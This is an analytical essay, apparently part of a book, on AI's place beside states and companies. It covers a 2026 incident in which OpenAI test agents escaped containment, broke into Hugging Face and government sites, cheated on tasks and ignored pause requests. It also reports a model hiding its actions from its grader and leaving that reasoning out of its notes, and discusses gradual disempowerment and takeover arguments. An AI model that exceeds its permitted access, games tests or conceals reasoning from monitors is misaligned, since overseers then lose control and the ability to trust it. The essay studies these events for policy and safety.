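People at OpenAI could have prevented the attack. In late May one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the finding was. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed the agents on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.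 By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

Other break-ins came to light in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, in mid-2026. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found these intrusions, which OpenAI had missed. Another OpenAI agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox.

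The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Who answered for it

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it "might be the last one we get". OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and extended its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new controls add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for some parts of training. When a monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures are a real burden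 for a company in a race, but a developer that has lost control of part of its own systems has selfish reasons to accept them.

State governments went further. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded explanations from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that its testing was a public nuisance (a danger to the community at large) and that the company broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading people about safety. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the complaint as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous.

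According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations, the two OpenAI defendants would owe $400,000 between them. By OpenAI's estimate, its heaviest users of coding agents each spend that much in less than three weeks. The court could count violations differently, but the state's other demands matter more. California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's monitoring and testing, and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

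OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Incidents elsewhere support its claim about other laboratories, but a problem this common is also foreseeable. No court has ruled yet. A legal advocacy group has separately sued OpenAI under California's law against hacking.

Washington has mostly relied on the companies to police themselves. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that in mid-September President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax". Days after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed the government websites, he praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and signed the voluntary Accord. His task force later told companies to report rogue behaviour, but no federal case against OpenAI over the break-ins has become public.

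The Commerce Department had been much harder on Anthropic in June, over a weakness that someone might have exploited, than it was on OpenAI, whose agents had got into the department's own website. One difference is that Anthropic's models were on sale, while OpenAI had kept the main model behind the July attack for internal use and deactivated it after the incident. An order like the one in June would therefore have had little to stop. But the difference doesn't explain why the federal government left it to California to seek penalties.

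### A fourth actor beside people, states and companies

Five months before the break-in, *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposed treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The paper argues that lawmakers keep handling AI by analogy with older technologies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, treats it sometimes as a product that must pass a safety assessment, sometimes as infrastructure and sometimes as an intermediary like a social network. Each analogy brings its own rules, which overlap and conflict with the others. All these analogies assume that AI is a means by which other actors exercise power.

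Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat AI systems as actors for the same reason we treat states and companies as actors, which is their position in society and their effects on it. The proposal doesn't make AI systems persons or depend on whether they are conscious. It traces five kinds of power among the four actors: economic power, power over knowledge, power over public narratives, formal authority and physical power. The remedy borrows from constitutions that divide power among branches and levels of government. Many institutions, along with AI systems, would check one another. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit the scheme to liberal democracies with market economies, so it offers little guidance on China.

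Some of their examples are weak, such as systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and trade shares with little human involvement. A bank that dislikes its lending software can change it, so the power still belongs to the bank.

The July agents are a better example. They meet List's conditions for an intentional agent because they had beliefs about their situation (including a false one about the marker), wanted to pass, and acted on both for days. An equally capable model that kept to its instructions would have failed the impossible exercises and left Hugging Face alone. No state or company wanted the attack, so an account of states and companies alone can't explain it.

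It is less clear whether the swarm was a group agent in Pettit's sense. Some members put the collective's aims ahead of their own and waited when a coordinator told them to, but others ignored requests to pause and got in one another's way. The attack on Hugging Face faded on July 12, when its main coordinators' runs ended, whereas a company that lost its managers would have replaced them.

AI systems are also not yet a party that states and companies have to negotiate with. Governments and companies bargain with each other, make promises and punish those who break them. Nobody bargained with the agents, and OpenAI deactivated the main model once it understood what had happened. The agents' aim came from OpenAI's test, although they pursued it in ways that OpenAI had not intended. The episode supports the direct-relations view because it began with a failure of control. Runciman's second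 forecast would come true only if AI systems lasted long enough and were independent enough that states and companies wanted their cooperation.

### Does calling software an actor excuse its owner?

Bonta objects to describing AI systems as actors, a description that can let their owners blame the software for the damage. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which he dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety.

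OpenAI's description of the attack as dangerous actions "that no human directed" is accurate, but it conveniently leaves out the choices people made. They tested an unusually persistent model on exercises that might have no solution, with weaker safeguards than customers get. According to New York Times reporting that Görgen summarises, employees had warned management months earlier that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests, and were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. That reply is also the best evidence in the episode for the institutional view, because competition from OpenAI's rivals presumably did a lot to shape the schedule.

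The objection is right about blame, but the agents could still have been actors. Owners are liable when their dogs bite people, even though the dogs decide whom to bite. Employers answer for much of what their employees do at work, and nobody thinks employees are tools for that reason. California's case depends on the models having some agency. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint's description of models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors. The state argues that a company that knows its models behave this way has a duty to guard against it.

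Bonta's worry would be justified if the law gave AI systems liabilities of their own. An AI system owns nothing, so if a court held it liable instead of its developer, nobody would compensate the victims. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues complain that current law doesn't make clear who is responsible when a company's AI system in effect makes the decisions, but they don't ask for legal personhood for AI systems. The simplest rule would hold whoever runs a system responsible for what it does, whether or not anyone directed it.

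List's distinctions help apply such a rule inside a company. The agents carried out the attack, managers had the authority to stop the tests, and engineers designed both the tests and the model. Only the managers and engineers could have acted on the warnings in May. California has so far named two OpenAI entities and no individuals, though it can still add up to 100 more defendants.

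## The argument that institutions will stop needing people

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because people failed to control them. But people could also lose their influence while every AI system does what its owner wants, if companies and governments no longer need people. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen in small steps, each of which seems sensible to whoever takes it, and that people might never be able to reverse it. It gives the fullest account of how Runciman's second forecast, in which states, companies and machines cooperate without people, could come true.

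### Why being needed matters

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though not perfectly or justly. One reason, they argue, is that people have explicit controls over institutions, such as votes and purchases. The other is that institutions need people to do their work, pay their taxes and fight their wars, so even a selfish leader has to keep enough of the population healthy, educated and willing.

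Being needed protects people even from leaders who dislike them. A mine owner who does not care about the miners must still pay them enough to come back tomorrow, and a general who despises his soldiers must still keep them from deserting. If AI could dig and fight better than people, the owner and the general would no longer need to do either.

People would keep their votes and their right to buy what they like, but both would give them less influence. Most people's spending money comes from wages. A government that ignores an election today risks strikes, tax refusal and mutiny, which threaten it only because it needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

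In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit writes that to the extent that civilisation suits people, it does so mostly because they are useful. The argument depends on usefulness mattering this much, so it is much weaker if elections alone would keep a government attentive to people it doesn't need.

### The economy, culture and the state

In the economy, companies replace workers once AI is cheaper or better. Wages then make up a smaller share of total income, and companies have less reason to produce what wage earners want. Managers also let AI decide what to buy, whom to supply and where to invest, because it decides faster. People could be richer than they are now and still have little influence over what the economy produces.

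The argument about culture is less familiar. Until now, every idea has depended on people to write it, spread it and live by it. A movement that told its followers to stop working or having children soon ran short of them, so the ideas that lasted were mostly ones that kept people alive and productive. If AI does a group's work and produces its books, videos and conversation, the group can prosper even if its ideas harm its members. AI systems may also exploit psychological weaknesses to hold people's attention.

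States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI to advise them on laws, draft them and interpret existing ones. Governments might eventually treat human judgement as a source of delay or a security risk. Citizens would find it harder to understand or challenge decisions, and there would be fewer officials who could refuse an order or leak it.

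Each of these losses would speed up the others. An AI company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend more on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Looser rules and a friendlier public then let it replace more workers. A government that depends on the company's taxes will hesitate to regulate it. People who have lost their wages have less money for parties, unions and newspapers that might oppose it.

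In the past, one part of society could often correct another. British factory workers organised and campaigned, and Parliament limited factory hours in 1847. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose influence over markets, ideas and governments at about the same time, and so could not use one to correct the others.

### An invented state and its taxes

A hypothetical country taxes only wages, at 40 percent, and the profits of AI companies, at 20 percent. Over several decades, AI takes over most of the work. The table gives yearly amounts in billions of the local currency.

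| | Start | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 400 | 100 |
| AI company profits | 100 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Tax on wages | 240 | 160 | 40 |
| Tax on AI companies | 20 | 160 | 400 |
| Wage tax as a share of revenue | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| Extra tax if wages rise 5% | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Tax lost if half the workforce strikes for a month | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Tax lost if a tenth of AI business moves abroad | 2 | 16 | 40 |

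Suppose better schools cost 10 billion a year and eventually raise wages by 5 percent. At the start of the process they bring in 12 billion in extra tax, so the government should fund them even if it cares only about revenue. Midway through they bring in 8 billion, less than they cost, and late in the process only 2 billion. By then, a strike that would once have cost the treasury 10 billion costs it little, but if a tenth of the AI business leaves, the government loses as much as it collects from all the country's workers.

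The government now has 440 billion to spend, up from 260 billion at the start. It could give everyone excellent schools and a generous income, but it no longer has a financial reason to do so. Voters could still elect a party that raised the tax on AI companies from 20 to 30 percent, which would bring in more money unless more than a third of the business left the country. So the companies' influence depends heavily on whether they can move abroad or persuade people that they will.

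Real governments have other taxes. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend relying on consumption taxes as wages shrink. These taxes would still give a government a financial reason to care about people with shares or other income of their own. But if people live on payments from the state, a tax on their spending only takes back part of those payments. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds this in its own model, where a consumption tax reduces the value of a universal basic income in proportion.

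Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. Governments would then have to tax AI capital directly, at about 4 percent a year in their simplest model. Relying on this tax would make governments even more like states that depend on oil revenue.

### What oil states did with their people

Political scientists call a country that lives on income from natural resources a rentier state. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the example of rentier states to argue for taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, before governments lose their incentive to do so. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Their rulers give citizens public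 jobs, subsidies and free health care, but very little say in government. So a state may still look after its people on its own terms even if it doesn't need their taxes.

Researchers have published hundreds of studies of whether oil harms the way a country is governed. In *What have we learned about the resource curse?*, Ross (2014) finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps to start violent conflicts in low- and middle-income countries. Evidence that oil prolongs authoritarian rule doesn't show that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

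Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, doubt even the link between oil and dictatorship. Oil countries may differ from others in ways that would have made them authoritarian anyway, in which case a simple comparison between countries would wrongly suggest that oil was the cause. Using much longer historical records, they argue that oil and minerals did not make democracy less likely. Other researchers who reanalyzed their data thought each side was partly right.

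Several oil producers have remained responsive to their citizens. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* lists Norway, Canada and Denmark as stable liberal democracies with no sign of a curse. It also reports that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. (It counts Venezuela as a democracy, which is no longer true.) The political scientist Thad Dunning, whose research it cites, explains that if oil pays for public services, rich people have less reason to fear that voters will tax them, or to support a coup. AI revenue might have the same effect.

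Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969, so its voters and courts could decide from the beginning what happened to the money. A dictator who finds oil can spend it on staying in power. Today's democracies would be in Norway's position when AI revenue arrived, which is reassuring as long as their institutions are still working well by then.

Oil revenue can fund a state, but AI could also do the work of its employees. Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, police and fight, and the Gulf monarchies, which hire many foreigners, still need people willing to come. AI companies can also threaten to move abroad, while an oil field can't be moved. For both reasons, the danger is probably greater than the experience of oil states suggests, and Norway's success is less reassuring for democracies than it first appears.

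### Nobody has to want it

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the argument with an imaginary hammer company that employs factory workers, managers, accountants and salespeople. A technology company then releases AI agents that can run the office and robots that make hammers far faster.

Suppose the owner is fond of her staff and keeps them. Her competitors automate and sell cheaper hammers, and her customers leave. She must then dismiss her workers or go out of business, and they lose their jobs either way. This happens even though the robots did exactly what their owners wanted, and the competitors were only trying to sell hammers and had no plan to deprive people of influence.

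A company that keeps people in charge of decisions is also at a competitive disadvantage. If a manager has to approve each order, her company responds more slowly than one whose agents deal directly with a supplier's agents. At Anthropic, people already read almost none of their agents' transcripts, because there are far too many. Delay is more dangerous for armed forces, since a country that waits for an officer to approve every target may lose to one that doesn't. This is presumably one reason Trump and Xi thought human involvement in military AI was worth an agreement.

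If a law required every hammer company to keep human managers, none would be at a disadvantage to its domestic competitors, but foreign companies could still undercut them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues that stopping gradual disempowerment would take coordination on an unprecedented scale and far more restrictive measures than preventing the development of AI that could cause it. He may be too pessimistic about narrower rules, since countries already reserve some decisions for people, such as court verdicts, and accept the delay.

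If the argument is right, it strongly supports the institutional view. Even if everyone had an honest and obedient AI assistant, most people would still lose influence, because the pressure comes from rival companies and states. The direct-relations view explains a smaller part of the process, in which individuals hand over tasks and judgements one at a time. An official who insists on reading the files is resisting this in a small way.

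### Would the owners lose power too?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the work on AI-enabled coups, doubts that humanity would lose control if AI systems were aligned. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that the income from automated work has to go to someone, and that people own the capital. AI can invest their money for them. Even if AI systems produced most culture, people would pay for it, so producers would have to give them what they wanted.

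Davidson makes a similar point about governments. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI is truthful, it will warn them before they lose control, and they are few enough to agree on limits. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

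Defenders of the argument have two replies. First, an AI system that does what its developer wants counts as aligned in the usual sense, but it won't necessarily protect anyone else. Second, owning shares may be less safe than it sounds while technology transforms the economy, because the new wealth may go to companies that existing shareholders don't own. English aristocrats owned most of the land and dominated Parliament when the Industrial Revolution began, but factory owners and bankers took much of the new wealth. English kings similarly kept their titles but lost nearly all their power.

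These examples show that people at the top can lose out without a revolution. But the aristocrats lost to other people. For all of humanity to lose, AI systems would have to own property or control it for their own ends, and Davidson sees no reason why competition would cause that. An owner can let AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. Davidson has the stronger argument on this point.

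This is little comfort to most people, because the disagreement is mainly about the last few thousand people with power. Davidson accepts that states could lose their incentive to look after ordinary citizens, and that power could gather in the hands of a few owners, executives and officials without any of them trying to seize it. In the invented country, the AI companies' shareholders do very well.

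Davidson also tried to build the most convincing version of the argument. He imagines about 20 frontier companies, with hundreds of others adapting their models for sale. The models are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People come to accept that AI sometimes pursues pointless aims of its own, and they prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the risks. Anyone who refuses to use such systems falls behind. He found this more persuasive than he had expected, but he doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment for years, and he expects them either to solve the problem or to turn out badly misaligned.

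He even thinks that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a serious mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. He may be right that such AI would make better decisions, but that doesn't settle whether people could take the decisions back if the AI, or whoever instructs it, later went wrong.

### Would voters be enough?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on the legal liability of AI agents, is more hopeful about democracy. It argues that someone will receive the gains from automation, so governments can redistribute them to people who lose their jobs or to everyone through a basic income. It relies on politics to address other kinds of disempowerment, arguing that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Mowshowitz, who takes most of the argument seriously, also doubts that representation depends so much on who pays taxes.

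Pensions are good evidence for this view. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, and politicians who try to cut the payments tend to suffer politically. But pensioners have working children, and workers expect to be old one day, so the people the economy needs also want the state to treat pensioners well. No country has yet had an electorate in which hardly anyone was economically necessary.

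*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises the opposite difficulty, that institutions may already serve most people badly. It asks how Kulveit and colleagues know that today's systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and whether people who put up with a system are necessarily satisfied with it. It cites a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that the majority of citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

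*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that people may lose influence faster than Kulveit and colleagues expect, because the institutions that should correct the problem are already weak. This weakness is also a problem for their theory, because the American economy needed nearly all its workers between 1981 and 2002, yet this evidently did not give them much say over policy. Gilens and Page acknowledge that ordinary citizens often get what they want because richer people want it too. Being needed may therefore protect people's wages and public services better than it protects their influence over laws.

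### Would people let it happen?

Davidson expects people to respond better to a gradual change than to a sudden takeover. They would have time to see what was going wrong, and AI could help them fix it. More people would want to reverse the process as their losses grew.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss speeds up another, but none in which a loss provokes resistance that slows the process. He thinks they treat technology as the driving force and leave out the conflict that sociologists would expect in any society changing so much. He compares new technology to a door that its inventors have opened, since other people still decide whether to go through it.

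How people respond also depends on what they expect. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Jedlička argues that expecting very powerful AI could similarly cause political upheaval before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity". Fear could lead to strikes and bans while companies still need workers, which is when strikes are most effective.

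That timing matters because resistance gets harder as the process continues. In the invented country, a strike costs the treasury 10 billion at the start and 2 billion near the end. People may not be angry enough to strike until striking has lost most of its effect. Jedlička claims only that resistance makes many more futures possible, some of which involve violent conflict, not that it would succeed. His criticism is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but a weaker reason to think it unlikely.

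The argument also requires AI to replace people almost everywhere, including in physical work, and to stay cheaper than they are. If AI mostly makes workers more productive, companies will still need them. Korinek and Lockwood note that customers may still want people to provide some goods and services even when machines are extremely capable. Demand for human nurses and musicians would give those workers some bargaining power, though their taxes probably wouldn't be enough to fund a modern state.

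### Jobs, taxes and governments so far

Some people in the industry already treat the danger as urgent. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks the abilities of robots, told CBS News that gradual disempowerment was at the top of his list of worries. Direct evidence that it has begun is hard to find.

EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an MIT study of more than 20 companies, which found employees moving into supervisory roles as AI took over tasks. This fits the first step of the argument, but it also fits ordinary automation, in which machines do the routine work and people move on to something better. Supervisors may have more bargaining power than before if the company relies on their judgement, but they have less if they approve whatever the AI proposes. The sample is also too small to show much about the whole economy.

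There is a careful model of how AI could affect taxes, but no shift has been measured. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses European Union accounts from 2023 to estimate what would happen if AI let capital take over more tasks. In its main scenario, capital's share of tasks rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 in public services. The economy grows by 12 percent, but more of the income goes to capital, which governments tax less than labour. If public services grow as much as people want, the budget deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of the economy.

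If governments instead keep public services at their present level, the deficit falls by 1.5 percent of the economy. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without raising the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent. A government therefore has to choose between providing less than citizens want and finding new taxes. A government that responds to its citizens would presumably choose differently from one that no longer needs them.

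Bastani and colleagues do not predict which choice governments will make. In their main scenario, wages also rise because companies still need workers for the remaining tasks, so workers do much better than in the invented country. The outlook is worse if foreigners own the new capital, since the deficit can then rise even when services don't grow. This is a concern for Europe, because most leading AI developers are American.

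AI developers cannot yet replace wage earners as a source of tax revenue. Anthropic is still making heavy losses, so it has little profit to tax. Governments will depend on wage earners for some time.

Governments use AI widely, and the Pentagon came to rely heavily on Claude. This is only weak evidence for the argument, because it doesn't show that officials have become less attentive to citizens. Better evidence would be an agency that replaced its staff with AI and then became harder to influence through complaints, courts or elections than a similar agency that kept its staff.

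AI developers come closest to the conditions Kulveit and colleagues describe. Agents already do much of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2023, OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman back as chief executive by threatening to leave. The threat worked because the company was worth little without them. If they made the same threat today, the board would at least have to work out how much the agents could do without them.

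## Two opposed objections: AI's own goals will decide, or AI is an ordinary tool

People could lose their influence even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a sufficiently capable system would obey anyone. They run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that such a system would pursue its own goals, whichever state or company built it.

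The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with the institutional view for the opposite reason. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic measures. If either objection is right, Runciman's picture of states, companies and machines dealing with one another is wrong, because the machines would either soon have no need to deal with anyone or be only tools that people use.

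### From training to extinction

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's central claim is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. The argument first holds that machines can become much more intelligent than people. A critical review in Lawfare explains that nothing in physics forbids this, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons also once seemed out of reach.

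A developer would then have to give the machine the right goals, but training doesn't let anyone specify goals directly. Yudkowsky and Soares call AI systems "grown, not crafted". Engineers set up billions of numbers, and a training procedure adjusts them until the model's output scores well. The procedure rewards behaviour, and many goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever an automatic marker accepts its answer. A model whose goal is to solve problems and one whose goal is to satisfy the marker will score equally well until they face a problem they can't solve and a marker they can fool. OpenAI's agents were in that situation in July, or thought they were. Evolution similarly selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception.

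The next step in the argument is that a far more capable system with the wrong goals would defeat us. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so the system would seek resources and resist shutdown. Most of the goals it might have also leave no place for people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which catalogues the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records 14 versions of this argument from 12 speakers. It also records a simpler argument, from four speakers, that people could not control or negotiate with something that can predict and exploit them. This directly challenges Runciman, because states and companies can bargain with an AI system only if they have something to offer it or threaten it with.

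Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone will die "if any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. In the race model, a team that takes complete precautions runs no risk, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that even the most careful team would almost certainly fail.

How much this weakens the institutional view depends on how far developers' chances of success differ. If the most careful developer had a 5 percent chance and the most reckless had 1 percent, the choice of winner would change the risk by only 4 percentage points. If their chances were 60 and 20 percent, it would change the risk by 40 points, and whatever determined the winner would matter a great deal. So the institutional view is compatible with considerable pessimism about AI, but not with near-certainty that every developer would fail.

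### Are companies already superintelligent?

Runciman's history gives some reason for hope, because people have lived for centuries with artificial agents that are stronger than any individual and pursue other goals, such as profit. AI Impacts, a research group, published the objection that an argument for the danger of advanced AI also seems to apply to corporations, which have not killed everyone.

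AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, a collective one combines many lesser minds, and a quality one thinks better than people. Companies come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than existing groups.

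Yudkowsky gave his own reasons for rejecting the comparison in an article for Arbital, an online reference site. He argued that a company greatly outperforms its best employee only at work it can divide up. Boeing can design a better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, but a company playing the board game Go could do little better than choose its strongest player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move. Companies also think no faster than their staff, can't redesign their staff's brains, and often follow strategies that outsiders can see are bad. There are also limits to what companies will do, because they consist of people. Tobacco companies did great harm, but their employees would have balked at killing everybody, including themselves.

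These are good reasons not to treat the history of companies as a guide to superintelligence. They apply less clearly to the large groups of AI agents that developers use now. Such a group divides its work as a company does, but every worker can be a copy of the best one, and the developer can retrain them all at once. The group also has no human employees who might refuse to cooperate.

### What reviewers doubted

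Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the book except on how certain its conclusion is, and in his *Book Review* he inserts "probably" before "dies". In *More Was Possible*, Collier finds the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent, with premises they don't fully explain and examples that don't quite make sense.

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published by Understanding AI, says that many people in the AI industry accept that superintelligence is coming and will be powerful, but think they can give it good goals. The article instead argues that Yudkowsky and Soares greatly overestimate how much the technology will transform the world and underestimate how easily people could stay in control.

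Yudkowsky usually answers that we can know a chess program will win without knowing which moves it will make. Narayanan and Kapoor think games are misleading here. Computers beat people at chess because rapid calculation decides the game, whereas luck and missing information limit everyone in most human affairs. A very intelligent general, for example, still can't see troops behind a hill. But speed helps in hacking, where an attacker can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works, so the chess comparison fits some kinds of power better than others.

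### What tests show about goals

The most direct evidence on how precisely anyone can set a model's goals is in system cards, the reports developers publish on how a new model behaved in tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes the results for the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026. When someone asked the model to end one evaluation job, it shut down others too. Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings and found patterns linked to concealment and strategic manipulation. In one training episode, the model worked out how to hide its actions from the system grading it but left this reasoning out of the notes it was supposed to think in.

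Anthropic reported that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. It called the final model "greatly improved" but added that reckless and deceptive actions "do not appear to be completely absent". OpenAI's results are also mixed. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's failings. It later disclosed six further cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

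This supports the first half of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The two developers with the most experience still can't specify what a model will try to do, and they find out by testing it. The improvement between versions of Mythos is evidence against the second half, since developers noticed bad behaviour and trained much of it away.

How reassuring that is depends on whether the training removed the unwanted aim or only its visible signs. The episode with the missing notes shows why this is hard to tell. A grader can't penalise reasoning it doesn't see, and penalising only the reasoning it does see may teach the model to hide more. Test results are also less reassuring when a model can recognise a test, as GPT-6 Astra often could. Examining a model's internal workings is promising because it doesn't depend on what the model writes down.

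No model so far has been able to take control of anything that its developer couldn't take back. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the methods that work on these models to fail on the first model that could take control and keep it, and developers would then be unable to correct the failure in a later version. Nobody can test this prediction directly, which is a large part of why informed people still disagree about it.

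### Why would anyone build it?

It is odd that anyone is trying to build superintelligence if it would kill everyone, including its makers. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that OpenAI and other large companies are now attempting what the book describes. Defenders of the institutional view can answer that competition drives these companies to try. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists humanity's loss of control over AI as one of three risks of an arms race, and the one policymakers know least about.

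According to this reply, states and companies have most of the responsibility until someone switches the system on. Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept this. They want an international ban, which only governments could agree to and enforce. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes their quarrel with more moderate safety advocates, who think a cautious tone preserves their access to government and industry. Their own organization, MIRI, thinks the public is ready for a blunt warning. Both sides assume that institutions, under pressure from voters or experts, will decide whether anyone builds the system.

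But competition can only be part of the explanation. In the race model, a team gains nothing by winning with an AI that is certain to cause a disaster, so a team that believed Yudkowsky and Soares would have no reason to race. Teams race because they think they have a fair chance of staying in control, or at least a better chance than their rivals. Their beliefs about alignment therefore matter as much as their rivalry, and a frightening enough test result could change what they do even if the law and the balance of power stayed the same.

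### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" doesn't imply that it is unimportant. They expect AI to change most jobs, but they reject the idea that it will itself be an agent in determining its future. Their case has one part about speed and another about control. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the two parts rest on mostly different arguments, so a reader can consistently accept one without the other.

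The part about speed separates four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a better method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms start using the products, and organisations then reorganise to benefit. Each stage has its own delays. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings, their production lines and the way they trained workers, and the benefits appeared in productivity figures only nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to collect experience on real roads without killing people.

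Releasing a product to everyone overnight removes only one of these delays. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. People who expect faster change reply that all this evidence comes from weak systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out their argument that a highly capable system could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve its own deployment problems. *AI is not normal technology* argues instead that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that wouldn't show the technology is normal.

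Most of the economy still matched the slow forecast in 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor report that he agreed with them about jobs. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that seemed easy to automate. In November the historian Lee Vinsel called people's adoption of generative AI "boring even" in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026).

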